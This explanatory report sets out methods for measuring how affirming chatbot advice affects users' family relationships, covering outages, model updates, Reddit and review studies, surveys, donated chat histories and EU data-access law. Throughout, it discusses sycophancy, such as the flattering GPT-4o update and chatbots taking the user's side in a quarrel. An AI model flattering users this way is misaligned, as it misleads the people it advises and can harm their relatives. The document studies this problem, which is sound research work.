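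Outages are frequent, and their timing has little to do with events in users' families. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, catalogued 5,868 outages at 30 AI and internet providers between January 2025 and October 2026, and used them to study people who write automated cryptocurrency trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by a third, while programs already in use traded as normal. To study that trading, Wu compared each outage with the same hours on nearby days or on the same weekday in earlier weeks, and discarded comparison periods that overlapped with another incident.

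A similar study could examine what people do when they can't get advice from a chatbot. If the chatbot fails at ten in the evening, the woman might ring a friend or her sister, try another chatbot, or go to bed. Observing this would help establish the counterfactual, which transcripts cannot show. But an outage removes the chatbot's advice altogether and lasts only hours, so studying one would reveal little about the effects of a year of mild affirmation. Wu could not observe whether programmers switched to another provider, and researchers studying advice would need to ask people whether they had.

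**New models** offer the best prospects because the change can last for months. A single update is hard to interpret, since a model that affirms less may also reason better or sound colder. Comparing several updates is more informative. If people make more first moves after updates that reduce affirmation, but not after updates that improve other abilities and leave affirmation unchanged, better abilities are unlikely to explain the increase.

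A staged release would be better still. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) estimates that AI wrote more than half of the petitions started by people with access during those weeks. The staggered launch therefore created a large change in exposure and a clear comparison group. A chatbot company could create similar conditions by releasing a less affirming model in some countries first.

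### What posts and reviews can show

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Reddit users who mentioned "my Replika", an AI companion. It compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The three comparison groups were people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about films or cute animals. Matching people on their earlier activity, vocabulary and expressions of distress left 1,984 Replika users.

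Language suggesting loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased more among Replika users than in any comparison group. So did language focused on other people, which the researchers count as a good sign. Other results depended on the comparison group. For example, Replika users posted less often relative to the chatbot group but more often relative to the voice assistant group.

The consistent rise in lonely language is more worrying, but it doesn't show that Replika caused loneliness. Someone whose partner has just left may download Replika and start writing about loneliness in the same week. Neither matching on the previous year nor checking for parallel trends would catch this, because the break-up happened just as the person joined. An update or a ban is better in this respect because users don't choose when it happens.

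In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) linked 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available when each reviewer wrote, and found that average ratings rose and fell between versions. The complaints were mostly about filters, login problems, advertisements and declining quality, though a few reviewers mentioned addiction or mental health.

Munira and Manikonda singled out versions whose average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars, but 0.3 was also the typical change between versions. Chance can produce such a change when a version has few reviews. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the average of 25 reviews has a standard error of 0.3. They did not follow individuals or use a comparison group, and they acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of updates from other influences.

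Posts also reflect what people consider worth posting. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. Posts about programming became rarer, probably because this use had become ordinary. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it began to rise around the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. But OpenAI had added memory to ChatGPT the month before, and Dai and colleagues do not claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the rise.

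In the week after GPT-5's release, at least 30% of complaints about it involved emotional engagement, although only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection. Researchers can therefore learn something from posts about how strongly some people feel, but very little about how many feel that way.

Software that detects emotions in posts adds its own errors. The classifiers that Yuan and colleagues used were about 90% accurate on test data. Like the graders of AI advice, they can produce more false alarms than correct detections when their target is rare. These errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if they stay equally common. They may become more common after someone joins a forum about AI companions, because that person starts writing about companionship, which a classifier can mistake for loneliness.

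Posts can quickly reveal new concerns and show when people began to discuss them, but they cannot show whether the woman rang her sister, and they leave out the many users who never post.

### How these studies go wrong

Most failures leave a sign that researchers can look for.

| Problem | Warning sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trends already differed | The gap between groups was changing before the event | Choose a closer comparison group |
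| Several things changed at once | Outcomes that advice should not affect also changed | Combine updates that changed different things |
| People switched chatbots | Use of rival products or VPNs jumped | Keep people in their original groups and record what they use |
| Updates came at different times | Standard and newer statistical methods disagree | Compare only with groups that have not yet had an update |
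| Exposure barely changed | Endorsement rates are similar before and after | Report the result as inconclusive |

When chatbots change at different times, a standard analysis can understate an effect that grows over time. Suppose chatbot A becomes less affirming in January and chatbot B does so in July. In each case, users make 2 more first moves per 100 quarrels than before the change during the first six months, and 4 more than before the change after that. A standard analysis partly uses chatbot A's users as the comparison for chatbot B's in July. Both groups then gain 2, so that comparison shows no effect. In the Facebook study, standard estimates stayed fairly flat after Facebook's arrival, while newer methods that leave out such comparisons showed a growing effect.

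The most common problem for studies of affirmation is probably that exposure changes too little. Suppose an update lowers the share of relationship questions that get an affirming answer by 10 percentage points. Under the assumptions in the earlier dilution example, the average effect across all users would be d = 0.002, less than a fortieth of the smallest effect the Facebook study could reliably detect. The effect would be 0.02 among people who were already asking about relationships, so researchers should focus on them.

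### Why national trends prove little

A graph showing that divorce or loneliness rose or fell after ChatGPT's launch would be weak evidence that AI advice caused the change. Eckles makes this criticism of similar graphs about social media and teenagers' mental health. Housing costs, divorce law and the aftermath of the pandemic can also affect relationships, and one country's trend has no comparison group.

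The effect could also be too small to detect. In the earlier example, extra separations among people who asked for relationship advice raised the separation rate for all users only from 2.00% to 2.01% a year, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide. A flat trend wouldn't rule out an effect either, since something else might have been improving relationships at the same time.

Even a real effect may explain only part of a trend. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. The calculation required strong assumptions, including that Facebook's effect never changed.

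### Preparing for the next update

Researchers usually learn about an update when it happens, which is too late to measure how people were doing beforehand. Parikh and colleagues point out that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. A programme to monitor relationships would need to be running before the update.

Researchers would survey the same 40,000 adults every three months, spreading the interviews evenly across the days. They would ask which chatbot each person uses, whether they have asked it about a relationship, whether they have quarrelled with someone close, and who first tried to make up. They would also ask about commuting, as a control outcome, and invite some of the participants' relatives to answer separately.

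The wording of survey questions should stay the same over time. Braghieri and colleagues used data only up to spring 2008 because a major revision of the health survey made later answers hard to compare with earlier ones. New questions should go at the end of the survey, where they cannot influence answers to the old ones.

To keep a dated record of the advice, researchers would put the same quarrels to the consumer versions of the main chatbots every two weeks, as described in the section on transcripts. They would also record which model each country and type of account receives, changes to the chatbots' memory, and outages. Companies' notices are not enough, since Wu found that 95% of AI providers' outage reports gave no cause.

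Public posts could provide an early warning. Dai and colleagues designed a monitoring method that limits false alarms even when researchers check new posts every day. When applied to past data, it would have detected the rise in emotional engagement with ChatGPT by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

Researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance. The plan might cover any update that changes a chatbot's endorsement rate by at least 10 percentage points, and compare that chatbot with others whose rate changed by less than 2 points. It should specify the primary outcome, the number of surveys before and after the update, the smallest effect that would matter, and what researchers will do if a rival also updates its model during the study. Researchers should first test the plan on dates without an update, and later publish the result for every update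 that qualifies.

If one respondent in ten asks AI for personal advice, the survey would include about 4,000 such people. If they were split evenly between updated and unchanged chatbots, the survey could detect an effect as small as about d = 0.07 from a single update, assuming that each person's answers before and after correlate at 0.7. The expected effect of a 10-point change is only 0.02. Detecting that would require analysing about ten such updates together, and would work only if nothing else had affected one chatbot's users more than another's.

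## Getting the data

A study of affirming advice has to link what the chatbot said, who received it, and what happened afterwards to that person and the people around them. In the babysitting quarrel, nobody has all of this information. The chatbot company has the reply, the woman knows whether she rang, and her sister knows how the call went.

Separate totals cannot replace data that link each user's AI answers to what that user later did. Suppose 1,000 users ask about a quarrel. The company reports that 250 of them got a sycophantic answer, and 40 of the 1,000 report in an anonymous survey that they cut off a relative. These totals don't show whether estrangement was more common among users who got sycophantic answers. If all 40 were among the 250, the estrangement rate was 16% for those users and zero for the rest. If none were, the rate was zero for those users and about 5% for the rest.

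The table compares the main sources for researchers who are not running their own trial.

| Source | What the chatbot said | Who received it | What happened later | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own analysis | Every answer | Account details and use over time | Only if the company asks | The company chooses the questions |
| Data donation | Full histories, with dates and models | Volunteers | Surveys of donors and willing relatives | Self-selection |
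| Public chat collections | Millions of exchanges | Very little | Nothing | Free, but no way to follow users up |
| Browser logging | Answers shown on a computer | Volunteers | Surveys | Misses phone apps |
| Access under EU law | Whatever a regulator approves | Users in the EU | Must come from surveys | Months of legal work |

Parikh and colleagues object that platform data leave out people who do not use the product, which is like studying smoking only among people who buy cigarettes. Such a study could compare heavy smokers with light ones, but it would leave out non-smokers, including those who breathe other people's smoke. Company logs likewise include the sister only through what the woman writes about her. Whichever source researchers use for the advice, they also need a survey that reaches non-users.

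### What companies can learn from their logs

Companies can analyse conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. The model then writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. The system discards groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. An analyst might learn that many people ask how to refuse a relative's request for childcare, but would not see their messages.

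This protects users, but discarding small groups also removes unusual cases, which may include some of the most serious ones. The company also can't match group descriptions to what individual users did later. For that kind of matching, it has to keep a score for each account and survey the account holder.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did something close to this in *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users about their feelings towards ChatGPT and compared the answers with those users' conversations. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The project also included the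 four-week trial by Fang and colleagues.

The study shows that a company can link logs to surveys while keeping the conversations private. It leaves open whether heavy use causes dependence or the reverse, and its survey was about people's relationship with ChatGPT, not with their relatives. The survey would also have been too small to answer our question. If one respondent in ten had asked for relationship advice, there would have been about 400 such people, and a comparison of two equal groups of them would detect only effects of about d = 0.28 or more.

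OpenAI could adapt the method by scoring affirmation instead of emotional cues, asking users who made the first move to reconcile after a quarrel, and repeating the survey six months later. But outsiders cannot make it do so. The company decides whether to run the study, which accounts to include and whether to publish, much as Meta set the agenda for the 2020 election studies. A company can therefore avoid a study if it expects the results to be embarrassing. Even if it publishes, other researchers cannot rescore the conversations with a better grader.

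### Histories that users donate

Users can obtain their own conversations and give them to researchers. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the histories of 300 people this way:

1. They recruited ChatGPT users through Prolific who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.
2. A website explained how to request a copy of one's data under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.
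3. Participants uploaded their conversations. They could also add other files, such as their ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers did not collect the file with names, phone numbers and email addresses.
4. Participants answered a survey about themselves and their use of chatbots.

Each donor received $5 for the conversations, $2 for the survey and up to $5 for the optional files. The collection contains 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average donor had been active for almost two years. About half the donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR does not generally apply, but ChatGPT offers users there a similar export.

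Donated histories have two advantages over conversations collected in a trial. Most donors presumably wrote their messages before hearing of the study, so they were not writing for researchers. The files also record the time and model of each answer, so researchers can compare models. For example, Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards. People also changed how they used ChatGPT over those years, so the model may not explain the whole rise.

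Researchers could score affirmation in the same files and ask donors about their relatives. With far more than 300 donors, they could also identify who asked about a quarrel during the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, without relying on anyone's memory. At their average rate, the 300 donors would have had about 770 conversations over the update's four days. If 1.9% concerned relationships, that would be about 15 conversations.

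A larger collection is affordable. Detecting an effect of d = 0.05 takes about 12,600 people who ask for relationship advice. Paying each of them $7 for a chat history and one survey would cost about $88,000, plus recruitment fees and follow-up surveys. Selection bias is a harder problem, because donors choose to take part and recruiting more of them does not correct for that.

The 300 donors were 61% male, and only four were 65 or older. The minimum of 100 conversations also excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT only a few times during a family crisis. Worse, the advice itself could influence who donates. Suppose 20 of 100 affirmed users and 20 of 100 other users cut off a relative, so affirmation made no difference. If everyone donates except ten estranged people in the second group, who do not want to revisit the criticism they received, the estrangement rates among donors will be 20% and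 11%. As with surveys, it helps to recruit people before they quarrel and ask for their chat histories later.

Donors can consent only for themselves. Karnam and colleagues found details about family or friends in 12.8% of the exchanges they analysed, or nearly 97,000 exchanges and more than 300 per donor. GPT-4o labelled the exchanges and matched human judgement on personal data only 79% of the time, so these figures are rough. The researchers had approval from an ethics board, kept the files on secure servers and promised to delete them within three years of the project's end. These precautions lower the risk of a leak, but a donor's sister still would not know that a university had an account of her family life.

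A donation site could reduce that intrusion by scoring the history on the donor's own computer and uploading only the scores. The researchers could not correct a poor grader later without the full text, so they would need some donors to share it.

### Public collections and browser logs

Public collections of chats are free, but they rarely show one person's use over time. WildChat comes from a chatbot service that tells users it will share their conversations. It has about 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, and according to Karnam and colleagues, nearly 95% of them had only one conversation. Only 837 users met the activity requirements set for the 300 donors. ShareGPT contains conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share through a browser extension, so it probably overrepresents answers that people found impressive or funny.

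These collections can supply realistic questions for testing chatbots, but they don't reliably show what advice the public receives. WildChat reaches OpenAI's models through the API, and Klem and Peters found that API and consumer versions can differ greatly in how often they side with users. Researchers also can't ask WildChat users what happened after the conversation.

With volunteers' consent, a browser extension can record conversations as they happen. It captures each answer exactly as the consumer version displayed it, and it can prompt the user to fill in a short survey the next day. It could also record visits to other chatbots, which a chat history from one company would miss. But volunteers know the extension is recording them, and may discuss their most private quarrels in the phone app, which it can't record. Logging therefore works best alongside donated chat histories, which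 researchers can compare with the log to see how many relationship conversations the extension missed.

### Requesting data under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can require a company to share data that it would rather keep. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the act gives researchers two kinds of access. One covers data that anyone can see on the service, which is of little use for studying private conversations. The other covers internal data, but only for "vetted" researchers studying systemic risks in the EU. The rules for this second kind are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). A request goes through these steps:

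1. **Choosing the data.** The company publishes a catalogue of data that researchers can request. They may also ask for data that is not in the catalogue.
2. **Applying.** Researchers apply through an online portal. They have to document their affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, funding and security arrangements. They must also explain why the study needs each kind of data.
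3. **Vetting.** Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers may apply to their own, but the coordinator in the country where the company is established makes the decision. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
4. **The request.** If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The amended Irish statute, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), obliges the company to comply.
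5. **Objections.** The company can ask for changes, for example because the data do not exist, and can propose mediation. Commercial interests are not an automatic reason for refusal, but they can lead to stricter security. A company that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal under Irish law, according to Matheson, a law firm.
6. **Access.** The company either transmits the data or lets researchers analyse them in a secure computing environment that the data never leave. It also has to supply documentation, such as codebooks and records of changes.

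The whole process can take up to 175 working days, or almost nine months, according to Tech Policy Press.

The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request would suit a study of affirmation well, since they include the content individual users saw, how they engaged with it, and the results of A/B tests of new features. A vetted researcher might ask for the results of a test like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update. But the law does not let researchers order a new experiment.

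### Whether ChatGPT's advice is covered

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. The company has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include giving vetted researchers access to data.

It is unclear whether the designation covers all ChatGPT conversations or only those in which it searches the web. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts "including by searching the web", and says the Commission can investigate "any related system". OpenAI's statement to PYMNTS, in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, refers only to "ChatGPT search", and the figure of 159.1 million users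 is for that feature.

Outside experts disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the new duties apply to the search function, but that there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites a Politico report that the designation may leave most conversations uncovered. In its example, a user's request for a list of election candidates would be covered, but a subsequent discussion about whom to vote for might not be. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the act in the European Parliament, thinks that risks such as emotional dependency on the chatbot fall outside its strongest obligations.

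Mast (2026) pointed out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that the Commission had not published the decision itself in early September. Mast, a legal scholar, considers the classification defensible and thinks that supervisors should look at how people in the EU use the service. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since reported a higher user count of about 185.6 million average monthly users in the six months to 30 September, but this figure again covers only ChatGPT search.

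If researchers could obtain only answers that used web search, their sample would be unrepresentative. Someone who asks how to divide the care of an elderly parent may trigger a search, but someone who asks "Was I wrong to hang up?" may not. A chatbot can also answer the woman in the babysitting quarrel without looking anything up. The sample would therefore miss the conversations in which affirmation matters most.

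The request would also have to concern a systemic risk. The act lists "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", and the effects of mild affirmation may not seem serious. Researchers could argue that a small average effect can include severe effects on a few people, such as those who lose their only close relative. The act also lists gender-based violence as a risk, which is a firmer basis for studying advice to people with violent partners. The act could therefore allow a request about advice, but nobody knows yet whether the Irish regulator would approve it or whether OpenAI would contest it.

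### Delays and refusals so far

Experience with other services suggests that getting the data will be slow at first. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data about the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The researchers applied on the day the portal opened, 28 October 2025, and received a refusal on 19 February 2026. Their application had failed five of seven criteria. For example, they had not adequately justified the data and time periods they requested, and their proof of university employment was in the wrong language. They now advise involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning.

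PPC Land (2026) reports that applicants withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's coordinator received by the end of 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. A Commission official told Brandstätter (2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*) that no researcher had obtained data by then. But in September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. This is a useful precedent because it also concerns AI-written text.

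Access to public data began earlier and has varied by company. X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to the research blog snurb.info. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and data that differ from what ordinary users see. Such differences would be especially harmful here, because a file that left out the chatbot's memory or the company's hidden instructions would not show why the chatbot took the woman's side.

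Researchers also have to specify which data they want without having seen it. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that people who are refused broad access on privacy grounds may not know enough to make a narrower request. For ChatGPT, it would help to know whether OpenAI already labels conversations by topic and whether it records which version each user had during an A/B test. Once the data catalogue exists, it may include this information.

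If researchers submit a perfect application in the first week of January 2027 and every step takes as long as the rules allow, they will get the data around September.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators have introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act several times, but Congress has not passed it. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations that require online services to share information with safety researchers, so access depends on what those regulations say. Researchers in both countries can still use donated histories or work with a willing company. They can also apply under the DSA. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that vetted researchers may be based anywhere, provided their research concerns risks in the EU.

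### A minimum dataset

To estimate an effect, researchers need to know which version of the chatbot the woman had, whether it took her side, and what happened next. They don't need most of the sensitive details in these conversations, such as why the sister wanted a babysitter. The table shows what a minimum dataset would contain about her.

| Item | The woman's entry | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|---|
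| Study code | A random number | Connects the advice to the surveys |
| Version | Usual or balanced, and whether chance decided | Provides the comparison |
| Date | The week of her first question | Shows what came before and after the advice |
| Topic | Conflict with a relative | Identifies people whom the advice could affect |
| Affirmation score | Endorsed her; did not raise her sister's view | Measures exposure |
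| Safety flag | No mention of threats or fear | Separates cases in which less contact may be good |
| Her surveys | No first move within 30 days | Measures the outcome |
| Her sister's surveys, if she agrees | Less close than before | Measures spillover |

If the company did not randomise anyone, the entry would give the model's exact version instead, so that researchers could use an update as a natural experiment. Recording the version also makes the exact day less important, because it shows whether each answer came before or after an update, even if the update reached users midweek.

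The file has to include everyone who joined, even people who never asked about a relationship or who stopped using the chatbot, so researchers can check whether one version drove certain people away. It should also give a separate score for each relationship conversation a person had during the study.

The work can be divided among three organisations so that none of them sees all the data. The company would keep the conversations and send the scores under a study code. A university would collect the surveys under a different code. An independent body would hold the list that matches the two codes and produce a joined file without names. This file should still stay in a secure environment, because someone who knows a participant might recognise her entry. For example, a sister who knew she had taken part might identify her entry from the week they quarrelled and learn what she had told the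 researchers.

The company should not be the only one to decide what counts as affirmation. Researchers would supply the grader and fix its instructions before the study begins, and the company would run it on every eligible conversation. An auditor would check that the company had left none out. Human readers would also need to check the grader on some conversations from consenting users. They would need to read about 200 acceptable answers from each version to estimate a specificity of around 95% to within three percentage points, and a separate sample of sycophantic answers to estimate sensitivity.

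The best time to ask for consent would be at the first survey, before any quarrel arises. Participants would agree separately to having their conversations scored, having those scores linked to their survey answers, and having a few of their conversations read in full. Someone could accept the first two and refuse the third, and the file would then contain none of the text of their conversations.

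Such a narrow request should also be easier to justify under Article 40, which requires the data to be necessary and proportionate. But a company can object that it does not have the requested data, and OpenAI may not have affirmation scores for past conversations. Researchers might then have to request the full conversations, score them inside the secure environment and take out only the results. That would mean asking for far more sensitive data than they want to keep, so they should first ask the company to run their grader voluntarily.
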